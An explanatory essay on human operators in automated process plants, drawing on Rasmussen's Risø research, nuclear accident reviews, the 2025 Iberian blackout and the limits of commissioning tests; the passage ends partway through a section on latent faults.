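# Human operators of automated industrial plants and the problem of intervening in unplanned situations

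## Automated plants, control rooms and the commissioning test

A process plant makes a product or generates power by passing material and energy through a chain of vessels, pipes and machines. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations are the usual examples. In a modern plant, automatic equipment handles nearly all the routine control. A few operators in a control room monitor the plant on instruments and screens, and step in when the automatic equipment fails or does not suit the situation. "The designer" is a collective name for the engineers who specify the plant, its automatic control, its displays and its procedures.

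Companies usually treat design and operation as separate phases. The designer finishes, the plant passes its tests, and the operating company, which owns the plant, takes over. From the 1960s onwards, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at the Risø research laboratory disputed this separation. They argued that operators who meet a situation nobody prepared for are continuing the designer's work and need the designer's knowledge to do it.

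### A heated vessel

*On the reliability of process plants and instrumentation systems* (Rasmussen, 1968) uses the task of keeping a temperature constant to show why a plant needs automatic control. An open bath of boiling water stays at 100 °C without any instruments, apart from the effect of air pressure, as long as heat is supplied. If the process needs 90 °C, the temperature depends on the heat supply, the temperature of the surroundings and other factors, so a person or a device will probably have to measure it and adjust the heating.

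An example is a vessel that must hold a liquid at 90 °C. A pump feeds liquid in at the top, a steam coil heats it, a cooling coil can remove heat, and the product leaves through a valve at the bottom. A float measures the level. The level controller compares this reading with the setpoint, the value it has to maintain (say two metres), and opens the outlet valve a little when the level is too high or closes it a little when the level is too low. The float then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. This cycle of measurement, comparison and correction is called a control loop. A second loop controls the temperature by adjusting the steam valve.

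Other devices deal with larger departures. An alarm sounds in the control room if the temperature reaches 94 °C. An interlock, a device that blocks an action while set conditions hold, keeps the steam valve shut whenever the liquid is below the heating coil. At 98 °C an automatic shutdown system with its own temperature sensor cuts off steam and feed and opens the cooling fully. Engineers call this last kind of equipment automatic protection.

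Protection differs from control in how it acts as well as in its urgency. A control loop works all the time, and each correction can reverse the one before. An automatic shutdown acts once, when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and as Rasmussen pointed out, it cannot cancel its action if the result is bad. It can also fail in two ways. It may stop the plant unnecessarily, which loses production, or it may not act when it should. Normal running doesn't reveal the second fault because it never triggers the shutdown, so somebody has to test the system regularly with a simulated signal.

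The loops can correct many disturbances. If scale builds up on the heating coil, the temperature loop opens the steam valve further and the liquid stays at 90 °C. But a loop works only while its measurement is accurate and its valve has the expected effect. If the float sticks at a reading slightly below two metres, the controller keeps closing the outlet valve while the feed continues, and the vessel fills to the brim although the instrument shows a level just under target. The loop has made the fault worse, and a more sensitive loop would have done so faster. This can happen without an alarm. An operator who notices that liquid is flowing in, none is flowing out and the level reading has not moved can work out that the float is wrong, although each of the three readings looks harmless alone.

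A stuck float is easy to foresee, and a careful designer fits a second level sensor. But when a fault occurs that the designer made no provision for, a person has to do the kind of reasoning this example shows.

### From the valve wheel to supervisory control

In the oldest arrangement, the operator stood beside the vessel, read a gauge and turned a valve by hand. The operator was part of the control loop, comparing the reading with the desired value and correcting any difference, as a controller does in an automatic loop. Rasmussen used a single block diagram for both manual and automatic control. The operator could also hear the pump and see a leak.

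Remote instruments first changed where people worked. Once compressed air or an electric current could carry a reading over a distance, companies gathered the gauges and valve controls of a whole plant on panels in a central control room. Automatic controllers took over the individual loops, while operators chose the setpoints and retuned a controller when its corrections were too strong or too late. Rasmussen found that people did this retuning in most automated plants of the late 1960s. It was practical to leave these tasks to operators because automating them required clear, objective and detailed specifications, whereas an operator could work from looser ones that took shape during training.

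Alarms then took over much of the watching. People are bad at watching steady readings for long periods and at remembering detailed figures, while the designer can usually define the normal state well enough for a device to detect a departure from it. The operator still had to judge what a departure meant and what to do about it. The whole job is called supervisory control, in which a person monitors automatic control, changes its targets, and steps in when it fails or does not fit the situation.

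The displays changed along with the work. A conventional control room had a separate meter or recorder for each measurement, so the operator could take in the pattern of many readings at once or pick out a single one. In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) wrote that this layout had evolved slowly from operating experience as the plants themselves developed. Process computers were about to replace it quickly. With a computer and a screen, the designer has to decide which readings the operator sees together before anyone has run the plant. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976), Rasmussen added that plants had grown so large that designers had to consider even very improbable failures, and that they could no longer rely on trial and error to develop the interface between operator and plant.

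Automation did not advance evenly through these stages. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that normal running and shutdown may be automatic in a process plant while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. She related the choice between automatic and manual control to how predictable the process is. People therefore keep the work that is hardest to specify. For example, holding the vessel at 90 °C is easy to automate, but bringing it back into service after a repair, with one valve replaced and some air in the feed line, is much harder.

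In normal running, operators see the result of every adjustment and correct the next one accordingly, so in Rasmussen's account experience soon replaces nearly everything the designer taught them. Abnormal conditions are rare and each is different, so experience of normal running is a poor substitute for the designer's instruction when they occur.

### Risø and the reliability of instruments

Rasmussen came to these questions from electronics. He worked at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which had its own research reactors. Kant (2016) recounts in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* that Rasmussen belonged to the laboratory's electronics group, for which the reliability of reactor instruments was a central subject, and that he began working on such problems in 1961. A January 1962 report by Rasmussen and his colleague P. Timmermann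 dealt with redundant instrument channels, which are independent sets of instruments that measure the same quantity so that the failure of one does no harm.

Even a calculation of the equipment's reliability contained assumptions about how people tested and repaired it. Duplicate channels help only if staff soon find and repair a failed channel, and only if no single event, such as damage to a duct carrying all the cables, can disable them together. Rasmussen warned that if failed channels are left unrepaired until the whole system fails, a redundant system can fail more often than one of its channels would alone.

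Engineers in the 1960s generally treated reliability as a strictly technical matter. Kant credits Rasmussen with recognising that the operator and the equipment had to be analysed as one unit, and gives two reasons why better equipment was not enough: a designer may overlook some combinations of rare faults, and extra equipment to guard against the very rare ones may not be worth its cost. People are flexible enough to deal with some of the remaining faults. The same flexibility makes them hard to predict, and in 1976 Rasmussen and a co-author called the human element "the imp of the system".

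In his 1969 paper, Rasmussen tested this thinking against 29 serious accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive sources. Most began during non-routine work such as initial operation, experiments or maintenance. Incorrect human action set off roughly three quarters of them, but simple slips of the hand mattered in only three, presumably, he thought, because designers had foreseen slips and guarded against them. He judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have chosen and carried out a suitable action if they had known the state of the plant. Automatic shutdown in reactors might have explained why slips did so little damage, so he also looked at about a hundred air accidents,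 where no such device exists, and found that slips played only a small part there too.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. Rasmussen said that the cases were so few and so complicated that they allowed only very general conclusions, reached by subjective judgement. The sample also leaves out every disturbance that an operator put right, since those produced no accident to report. It can show that operators who misread a plant's condition contributed to serious accidents, but we would need other data to estimate how often operators in general misread it or how often they rescue a plant.

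### Tests and handover

Before a new plant enters service, engineers run a commissioning test, a series of trials to show that it meets its specification. To test the heated vessel, they would fill it with water, check the float against a dipstick, raise the temperature, and confirm that the alarm sounds at 94 °C and the shutdown triggers at 98 °C.

For a power reactor, the same idea takes many months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, sets out good practice in *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014). Commissioning aims to show that the plant as built meets its design requirements and the safety requirements in its licence and safety analysis report, which examines how the plant behaves in normal operation and in postulated accidents. Staff test single components and then complete systems, all without nuclear fuel. They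 then load the fuel, start the first chain reaction, run at low power and raise the power in steps. Reviews separate the stages, and at some of them the regulator must agree before work continues.

The trials also provide baseline measurements for later comparison and let the operating staff get to know the plant and try out the written procedures. The IAEA asks for emergency procedures to be tried out only "to the extent possible", and it rules out any test that falls outside the assumptions of the safety analysis.

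Handover transfers responsibility for the plant, one system at a time, to the people who will run it. The operating group must control every system before nuclear testing starts. Each system comes with a package of documents: drawings of the plant as built, test results, records of design changes, operating and maintenance procedures, manufacturers' manuals, books of setpoints, and a list of open defects. The IAEA's list for the package has no separate entry for the reasons for the design, such as why a limit has its value or why a pump is there, though the IAEA does include "design criteria" among the training subjects for commissioning staff.

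The IAEA's guide describes commissioning as a gradual transition from construction to operation, in which operators take part early and designers remain available to review results and help correct defects. This process settles who is responsible for a plant that matches its specification, but not whether the specification covers every condition the plant will meet.

### The argument

The argument has four premises. (1) The designer of a complex plant cannot foresee every condition that will arise in it. (2) When an unforeseen condition arises, people at the plant must therefore complete the control strategy themselves by working out what state the plant is in, what it should do next and how to bring that about. (3) The commissioning test comes before this work and cannot check it, so design does not end when the plant passes the test. (4) People can do this work properly only if they have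 the designer's knowledge of how the plant functions and why it is built as it is, and the designer's criteria for choosing between actions.

Much of this was in print by 1969. Rasmussen wrote that the designer "cannot possibly foresee and analyse all relevant operational conditions" and must sometimes rely on an intelligent operator, who then needs information about the plant's anatomy and behaviour that is never needed in normal running. The third premise depends on seeing design and operation as parts of a single task. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) took that view in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, where they counted the designer and the operator among the three main agents of control, among whom the decisions must be divided.

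An engineer could accept the first premise but dispute the second, because the shutdown on the heated vessel acts at 98 °C whatever has raised the temperature, and so protects against causes that nobody listed. Rasmussen agreed that the designer can automate the step where a plant has a safe state that automatic action can reach in any circumstances. But he argued that an action that works in all circumstances has to be drastic, usually a full stop, and that a company cannot afford to stop its plant for every minor fault. Milder and more selective responses require the designer to foresee possible failures and classify them in detail, so designers usually left those decisions to an operator.

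That reply explains why the work falls to people, but it doesn't show that they will do it well, and Rasmussen did not claim that it did. Operators tend to explain a complicated failure as a coincidence of familiar small ones, such as a couple of faulty instruments, when they should first consider the rare and serious cause. Designers in 1968 had to choose between automatic action and a trained operator, and Rasmussen acknowledged that they had very little general knowledge of how reliable operators' decisions were.

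## What makes a situation unforeseen

The argument starts from the claim that no designer can foresee every condition of a complex plant. Testing this claim requires a definition of "unforeseen situation", which here means a plant condition for which the designer has prepared neither an automatic response nor a suitable procedure.

A situation is unforeseen, in the sense used here, if the designer made no provision for it, whether or not anyone imagined it. Suppose a fire next to the heated vessel warms the liquid to 98 °C and triggers the automatic shutdown. If the shutdown brings the temperature down, the designer's provision fits the condition, even if nobody thought of a fire. Now suppose the design team discussed losing the cooling water and the steam valve together but decided this was too unlikely to deserve a procedure. If it happens, the operator is in an unforeseen situation even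 though the team foresaw it in the everyday sense, so "unprovided-for" would be a more accurate term.

The word "fits" is harder to apply. Automatic equipment may respond as specified, or an operator may follow the written procedure exactly, and the response may still be useless or harmful. Often nobody can tell until the plant has reacted. Investigators can therefore say afterwards that a situation was unforeseen even though the operator could not have known this at the time.

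### Unfamiliar to the operator, unprovided for by the designer

An operator may never have met a condition that the designer analysed thoroughly. In his 1969 description of the operator's work, Rasmussen distinguished conditions that are new to the operator from those the designer did not foresee. When experience does not help, the operator may still recognise the condition as one covered by the designer's instructions. If there are no instructions either, the operator has to predict how the plant will respond to each possible countermeasure, which takes a detailed physical understanding of the plant.

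*Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction* (Taylor and Rasmussen, 1976) contains case stories that illustrate all four combinations. Taylor and Rasmussen collected them to show why operators' errors are hard to predict. They did not always record what the designer had analysed, so assigning the cases to combinations takes some inference.

Two diesel generators at a nuclear plant backed each other up. At 8:10 one morning, a crew got permission for a routine test that included inspecting the first generator. At 8:20 the foreman, who had overlooked the test, gave another crew permission to take the second out of service and add oil. Both generators were unavailable for 45 minutes. Everything about the situation was familiar, and the foreman could have prevented the overlap at the permission step.

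A power plant's designer had provided for low grid frequency. The instructions told the operator to disconnect load if the frequency fell below 58 cycles per second, to save the generator. But the operator had never experienced a real drop, only low readings from a faulty meter, and an operator with that experience may reasonably start to treat a low reading as a reason to recalibrate the meter. According to Taylor and Rasmussen, this happened during the 1965 blackout in the United States, and the plant lost a generator.

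An electrical fault occurred on a 125-volt supply at a nuclear plant. Staff had seen such faults before, but nobody had written an approved procedure for them. An electrician put a temporary connection in the wrong place and briefly cut power to instruments in several safeguard systems.

Ice caused the worst of the four incidents. It formed at the top of a 100-metre stack that discharged waste gas from a reactor. Over several hours the flow fell from about 2,800 to 2,200 cubic feet per minute, which was within the normal variation. When a low-flow alarm sounded, the automatic equipment started a second fan, which would have helped if the first had failed. The flow did not recover, even when operators tried another fan. Two of them went to look at the off-gas building, where the radiation monitor was climbing. They left when it read full scale, and the building exploded soon afterwards. Nobody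 on shift seems to have recognised the problem, and the prepared response did not fit it.

Only the electrical fault and the ice plug meet the definition of an unforeseen situation. The other two show that adequate provision does not prevent an accident if the person on duty misreads the condition or forgets what a colleague is doing.

### Three ways to end up without a response

A situation may be unforeseen because nobody imagined it, as was probably true of the ice plug. In other cases people knew that a fault was possible but thought it too rare, or its forms too varied, to plan for. Taylor and Rasmussen put the electrical fault in this group when they remarked that nobody can issue repair procedures for every possible fault on a live system. A situation may also be unforeseen because each fault is well known but nobody has analysed them together. This seems to have been true of an explosion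 at a butadiene plant in Texas City. A leaking valve let butadiene escape from a distillation column, and the liquid level at the bottom fell and uncovered the heating tubes. The tubes grew hot while vinylacetylene, a less stable substance, became more concentrated.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A wider search for hazards may reveal a condition that nobody imagined. Someone has to decide to spend money on a rare but known fault. Faults that are harmless alone require someone to study how they interact.

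Designers often leave a combination unanalysed because they think it too rare, and they can be badly wrong. Suppose that two safeguards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of service at a given moment. If they are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But one cause, such as a single foreman scheduling work on both, might put the second out of service in a tenth of the cases in which the first is out. The chance of losing both would then be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, although neither safeguard has become less reliable. Taylor and Rasmussen warned that such hidden links can change the probability of a serious event by several orders of magnitude.

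### What the 1969 accident review can support

Rasmussen's review of 29 nuclear accidents is the earliest systematic evidence for the argument. Rasmussen mainly concluded that operators in non-routine situations had difficulty identifying the conditions they were working under. Only about five of the accidents arose from routine operation, and technical failures started all of those.

The pattern differed between types of plant. At the reactor plants, staff had typically left equipment in an abnormal or unsafe state after a repair, an experiment or a calibration. The accident came later, when the operator at the console had too little information to notice, misread the information, or did not believe readings that indicated a rare and dangerous state. At the chemical plants, people doing an unusual job lost track of a complicated arrangement of valves, tubes and vessels, and the accident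 followed at once. In the hot-cell cases, a typical problem was that people's actions differed from the prescribed procedure. Staff had departed from a prescribed procedure in about a third of all the cases. Rasmussen's explanation was that such procedures guard against infrequent dangers and are a nuisance on ordinary days, so operators "improve" them and use up the safety margin.

Rasmussen found the same pattern in the hundred or so air accidents he compared. Most arose in complex, non-routine situations, typically a landing in bad weather, where the pilot had to combine what he saw outside with his instrument readings. Work on the ground had left few of the aircraft unsafe. Rasmussen presumed that this was because ground work on aircraft had become routine, unlike maintenance of nuclear plants.

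He also compared his figures with those from a British system for reporting ordinary faults. Human failures made up only 10 per cent of the reported faults, compared with roughly three quarters of the serious accidents. He took this to mean that designers find human failures harder to foresee, so more of them lead to accidents. Another possible explanation is that staff report a broken relay more readily than their own mistake.

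Twenty-nine cases are limited evidence. Even if they were a random sample of all accidents, 22 in 29 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 58 and 88 per cent. They weren't a random sample, because *Nuclear Safety* printed the events that its editors found worth reporting. One person sorted the cases, knowing how each had ended, and no second reader checked his sorting. His judgement that nearly all the operators could have acted properly if they had known the state of the plant is about a hypothetical situation.

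Another difficulty for the first premise is that "non-routine" describes the work being done, and a designer may have prepared for that work in detail. Staff departed from a procedure in a third of the cases, and in those cases somebody had foreseen the danger and written the procedure because of it. The review is therefore decent evidence that people misjudge the state of a plant during unusual work, but it does not show how many situations were unforeseen.

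### Departures from a target state

In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind (1982) argued that designers should provide a structure even for conditions they cannot list. They considered it clearly inadequate to automate the well-understood conditions and leave the rest to an operator with a general education in the process.

One proposal is to identify a disturbance by how the plant differs from a target state, which may be a normal, a specified or a forbidden state. The possible causes of a disturbance are endless, but the designer already knows the target states because they had to decide what each part of the plant should do.

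The heated vessel shows how this works. Let A be the area of the liquid surface, h its height, and q the flow in or out. Liquid can't vanish, so

A × (rate of change of h) = q_in − q_out

Suppose the meters show 2.0 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 1.6 flowing out through the product valve, but the level stays constant. Liquid should be accumulating at 0.4 cubic metres an hour, so the readings cannot all be right and complete. A seam may have cracked, a drain valve may be leaking, a meter may be wrong, or some of the liquid may be boiling off. The operator can stop the feed without knowing which of these is the cause, but someone has to find the cause before the fault can be repaired. Rasmussen and Lind wrote that the right level of description generally depends on whether the aim is to keep production going or to repair something. They described the plant at several levels, from its purpose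 down to its physical parts, using flows of mass and energy as the common language.

Rasmussen and Lind compared two ways of searching for a fault. The first matches the readings against stored patterns of known faults. It is fast, and a match gives the fault's name and often a remedy. The second, slower search starts from the normal working of the plant and looks for where the plant departs from it. This can locate a fault that nobody has named, but it does not provide a remedy, so people may have to make a plan on the spot. Rasmussen and Lind noted that an expert usually starts with familiar symptoms and changes to the slower search when the symptoms look unreliable. They suggested that a computer should start with the slower search and then ask the operator for information it lacks, such as the location of a recent repair.

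The Texas City explosion illustrates the method's potential and its limits. A meter recorded a continuous flow through a line whose valve was closed. Treated as a departure from the target state, that reading suggests a leak. The operator concluded that the meter was out of calibration, and a meter fault would have explained the reading equally well. Taylor and Rasmussen admitted that interpreting it as a leak relied on hindsight.

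Rasmussen and Lind reported plans for experiments but no trial of their proposal. They also acknowledged a circularity, since the right level of description depends on the operator's goal, which depends on the state the operator is trying to identify. The method also works only as well as someone has defined the target, and that definition was a weak point in Spain in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

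At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which allow a fairly exact test of the definition.

Many companies own the generators connected to a grid and set their own protective equipment, and the grid operator's control room staff cannot see or control all of them. No single team designed the whole grid, so "the designer" here means the regulators, grid operators and generator owners who together wrote the rules, chose the settings and planned the automatic defences.

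The problem was high voltage. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current network that moves back and forth without doing net work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. Spanish operators controlled voltage partly by manually connecting and disconnecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

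Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts their power factor, which determines this ratio, between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses up to 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption, and the voltage rises. Two Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. This funding matters for the review's comments on the grid operator, because investigators had also criticised generators' performance.

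On the morning of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, control rooms made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI, which warned that so many can impair operators' awareness of the state of the grid. Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate between parts of the network. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for such oscillations, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). They switched in more lines, reduced the flow between the two countries and put a direct-current link into a fixed mode. The oscillations died down, but the same measures raised the voltage, though it stayed within operating limits.

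Then events moved too fast for anyone to follow. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's final report, says that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute after 12:32:00, while voltages rose at many points. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says that 727 megawatts were lost around Badajoz at 12:33:16, that another 928 were lost across several provinces within the next two seconds, and that by 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

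Automatic overvoltage devices disconnected generators to save the equipment, in some places at lower voltages than the rules required. Each disconnection also reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the devices disconnected more generators. Then, as the frequency fell, automatic load shedding cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. The panel found that the load shedding met the applicable requirements, but the grid operators' defence plans were built mainly for falling frequency and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. EPRI thought that shedding load may even have made the overvoltage worse.

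The control rooms could do almost nothing in this last phase. At 12:32 operators had about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected, having disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the oscillations. They needed time to decide to reconnect the rest and to do it by hand, but only 22 seconds passed between the first transformer trip and the loss of step.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes that day's blackout as the first in continental Europe to involve cascading generator disconnections and rising voltage. But in slides for EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, Bialek wrote that the voltage rise itself "was NOT unexpected". EPRI agrees that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits in earlier years, sometimes by enough to disconnect generators or customers. According to Power Magazine, the panel also saw close similarities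 to a 2024 incident in south-east Europe.

The definition covers this mixture. Most of the contributing factors were known, but no prepared response covered them occurring together at that speed, so the blackout belongs with known faults in an unanalysed combination. It was unforeseen in the sense defined above, whether or not better analysis could have predicted it. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

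It also shows a weakness in describing trouble as a departure from a target. Spain defined its voltage target as a range, with an upper limit of 435 kilovolts on the main grid. The grid was near that target, by the official description, until about a minute before it failed. The Granada transformer disconnected with 417.9 kilovolts on its high-voltage side, well within the range. EPRI regarded the large, fast swings in voltage that morning as a sign of failing control, and pointed out that Spanish rules set no limit on how sensitive the voltage could become.

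The blackout supports the first premise of the larger argument but poses a problem for the second. Nobody had prepared a suitable response, but a person could not have worked one out in 22 seconds either. Operators' understanding could have made a difference only earlier that morning, if at all.

### Could analysis and automation empty the category?

The panel has recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and defence plans that react to fast changes in voltage. Once grid operators adopt these measures, a repeat of the April 2025 blackout should no longer be unforeseen. If every accident gives engineers another condition to plan for, and computers help them find the rest, perhaps no situation will remain unforeseen.

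A situation may be unforeseen because a plant has too many possible combinations of faults to consider each one. A plant with 1,000 components that can each fail in one way has 499,500 possible pairs of faults and about 166 million sets of three. These counts overstate the problem, because one automatic shutdown can deal with many combinations. Taylor and Rasmussen explained that the shutdown usually has time to act because most major accidents release stored energy that builds up gradually after a balance of mass or energy has been upset. If the temperature of a vessel reaches its limit no more than once a year, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, the vessel will overheat on average no more than once in 1,000 years, whatever the cause.

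This is a good argument, and for many process plants it eliminates much of the category. It requires a safe state within reach, as Rasmussen had already said, and a protective action that creates no new danger. The heated vessel meets these conditions, but the Spanish grid did not, because an action that was safe for each generator was dangerous for all of them together. Taylor and Rasmussen added that a safety system that can rescue a plant from any unsafe state requires the designer to have foreseen all failure states, including those caused by design errors, or at least to take responsibility for them. They thought the engineering effort too expensive for most plants of the 1970s. Computers have since made such analysis cheaper, but the argument still doesn't apply where there is no safe state.

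Automation also creates unforeseen conditions. Taylor and Rasmussen describe a reactor in hot shutdown, where a temperature trip was blocking the signal to the main steam valves. The controller whose signal was blocked kept adding up the difference between the actual steam flow and its setpoint. When the temperature rose far enough to lift the block, the accumulated signal opened the valves fully, and the pressure surge shut the reactor down. The staff had skipped a step for switching to manual control, and Taylor and Rasmussen noted that operators find it hard to foresee how instruments will behave in abnormal states.

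Finally, plants change after the analysis is finished, and the analysis doesn't cover the altered plant unless someone redoes it. At another nuclear plant, staff rewired a valve without authorisation, and the control room lights showed it open when it was closed. Gas containing hydrogen went into a sump and exploded. Authorised changes matter too. In March 2025, a month before the blackout, Spain's intra-day electricity market moved from hourly to 15-minute trading intervals with full authorisation. EPRI found nothing in the investigation reports about whether anyone had first assessed the control room's ability to cope.

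## Why passing a commissioning test does not complete the design

The argument from Risø implies that passing the commissioning test does not complete the design, because staff will have to make new decisions about what the plant should do, as well as carry out and maintain what the designer decided.

The conclusion that passing a commissioning test does not complete the design rests on five claims, which need separate examination. Trials cannot cover rare events. A safety calculation holds only under certain conditions. Safeguards can hide each other's faults. People change the plant and how they run it. Finally, an operator who meets an event that nobody analysed completes the design for it.

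### Rare events and short trials

Suppose that serious accidents at a plant happen at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of T years without an accident is then e^(−rT). Engineers who have seen T accident-free years can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate so high that such a run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit lies where

e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/T

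Showing that a plant's accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year requires about 30,000 accident-free plant-years. Four hundred identical plants would take 75 years to accumulate that much operation, and a single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 plant-years.

One year of trials without an accident shows only that the rate is below about three a year. It barely distinguishes a good plant from a bad one, because a plant that averages one accident in 100 years has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the year safely, compared with 99.99 per cent for a plant that averages one in 10,000 years.

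Engineers can test safeguards deliberately instead of waiting for accidents. If staff trigger a shutdown system 3,000 times without a failure, they can say with about 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. No commissioning team would trigger one shutdown that often, but companies can pool records from many plants with the same valves and sensors. Analysts then combine the figures for separate components into an estimate for the whole plant. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen wrote that engineers could no longer rely on extensive pilot-plant trials for large hazardous plants and had to calculate safety from data on simple faults and near misses.

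The objection is sound, and it removes the need to wait 30,000 years. But the commissioning trials then check only some of the inputs to a calculation, and the result still depends on whether the rest of the calculation describes the plant. For example, staff may test the heated vessel's shutdown by feeding a false reading of 98 °C into its electronics. This shows that the valves move as they should, but it does not test the sensor in the liquid.

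*Commissioning Risk Drift*, a preprint by Ayres, Bustami and Adam that has not been peer reviewed, describes a similar gap. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires companies to validate each safety function. According to Ayres and colleagues, hurried teams often do this while the process is stopped or running at part load, so some weaknesses appear only when a real disturbance requires the function to act.

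### Trials of the control room

Failure data can be pooled across valves because valves are similar and fail in a few known ways. Nobody has a comparable record of how control room crews handle an accident that has never happened, so companies test crews in simulators. Hollnagel (1981), in *The methodology of man-machine systems*, used a Scandinavian project on control room design to examine what such trials can prove.

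Verification, in his terms, means using a model of the plant to check that a new display or procedure does what its designer expected. Validation means establishing that the results on the model match those in the real plant. A verified design may still fail in use, because the model always omits some detail and nobody can be certain it doesn't matter. Even tests in an exact replica of the control room differ from real operation, because the operators know they are taking part in an experiment.

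Verification is also difficult, even when the aim is clear. Suppose a company wants a new alarm display to end wrong diagnoses. Hollnagel pointed out that observers may disagree about whether a diagnosis was correct, or even about what counts as one. He also noted that people who get the result they hoped for are less likely to ask whether it was luck.

Hollnagel separated two kinds of validity. Content validity is how closely the test resembles the real task, both technically and in how seriously the operators take it. Empirical validity is how well results in the test agree with results in the plant. Researchers can measure both for everyday operation, but for serious accidents they have no plant results to compare with. The simulator has the same problem, because its builders tune it against measurements from real plants and have none for events that have not occurred. Simulations are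 therefore less trustworthy for rarer events. He called agreement with a simulator "simulated empirical validity" and thought that researchers might do best not to use it, and instead to settle for content validity and admit its limits.

A crew that reasons well about one strange event in a test may not reason well about a different one in an accident. The skill should transfer if people diagnose faults with a few general strategies, in which case the test need not reproduce the accident. Hollnagel accepted part of this argument and thought that staff could learn some basic principles as well on a simplified system as on the real one. But he also saw that, described generally enough, playing chess is the same activity as handling a reactor that has lost its coolant, even though a good result in one is little evidence of how someone would do in the other.

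Even if crews succeed in ten simulated emergencies out of ten, the sample is so small that the true failure rate for emergencies of that sort could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the same 95 per cent confidence. A test team can also surprise the operators with an event that no procedure covers, which is a useful trial of how they cope, but somebody must first think of the event in order to program it.

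The choice of test scenarios remains a research problem. Workshop papers on control room validation, published by the nuclear agency OECD-NEA (2021), include a group on how to develop scenarios that support the conclusions with "reasonable confidence". Hollnagel held the designer and the researcher responsible for establishing validity, however hard that was. Simulator trials can expose a bad display before anyone installs it, but they cannot certify a control room for conditions that nobody has specified.

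### The conditions behind a risk figure

Since engineers cannot observe the accident rate of a new plant, they calculate it. In an earlier example, they calculated that the heated vessel would overheat once in 1,000 years, assuming that the temperature reaches its limit once a year and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. Both numbers depend on how people run and maintain the plant. Suppose the operating company pushes more product through the vessel, so the temperature reaches the limit ten times a year, and staff let the sensor's calibration slip until the shutdown fails once in 100 demands. The vessel will now overheat once in ten years on average. The risk has grown a hundredfold, even though the commissioning report was correct when engineers wrote it.

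Rasmussen concluded from this that an operating company should monitor the conditions assumed in a plant's risk analysis for the whole life of the plant. A risk analysis is a theoretical construction that links a model of the plant, and a set of assumptions about operation and maintenance, to a risk figure. Once a regulator has accepted the plant on the basis of that figure, the assumptions specify the conditions for safe operation. He found that companies typically used the analysis only to get the design accepted.

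Monitoring the assumptions requires a full list of them, which analysts may be unable to supply. Rasmussen considered hazard identification still an art that depended on the analyst's experience and imagination. Engineers can systematically search a drawing of pipes and instruments and cover nearly every path by which a fault might spread, but they have no such drawing of what people may do. Analysts also leave out whatever seems too normal to mention. Rasmussen's example was the statement that a short circuit caused a house fire. People who live in wooden houses with open wiring accept it at once, while people in brick houses ask what else was wrong. An analyst's unstated idea of a normal plant may differ from the operating staff's in the same way, and neither group will notice until they compare their ideas.

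Even a complete list of the conditions for safe operation would be hard to use. Rasmussen acknowledged that managers cannot read the safety report before each decision. The report also was not written for planning repairs. He proposed computer systems that would warn managers when they were about to violate a condition and show an index of the current level of safety. To save money, companies could adapt a standard analysis for each type of plant to their own.

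The need to monitor assumptions leads to new design decisions only when a company cannot or will not restore the original conditions. As long as staff can restore them, for example by recalibrating a sensor, the work is maintenance and the design was finished at handover. But the company in the example wants its extra output. It can go back to the old rate, add a second shutdown system, which changes the design, or recalculate the risk and accept a higher figure, which changes the safety target.

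### Faults that stay hidden

Defence in depth means designing several independent safeguards so that no single fault or error causes an accident. This works, but when one safeguard fails, the others prevent any visible effect, so nobody learns of the failure. Engineers call such a hidden failure a latent fault.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the delay matters. Let a safeguard suffer 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one in ten years. If staff check it at regular intervals and repair whatever they find, a failure lies undiscovered for half an interval on average. The fraction of time for which the safeguard is out of action is therefore roughly

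failure rate × interval ÷ 2

With monthly checks this is 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.4 per cent. With a check every two years it is 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2, or about 10 per cent.

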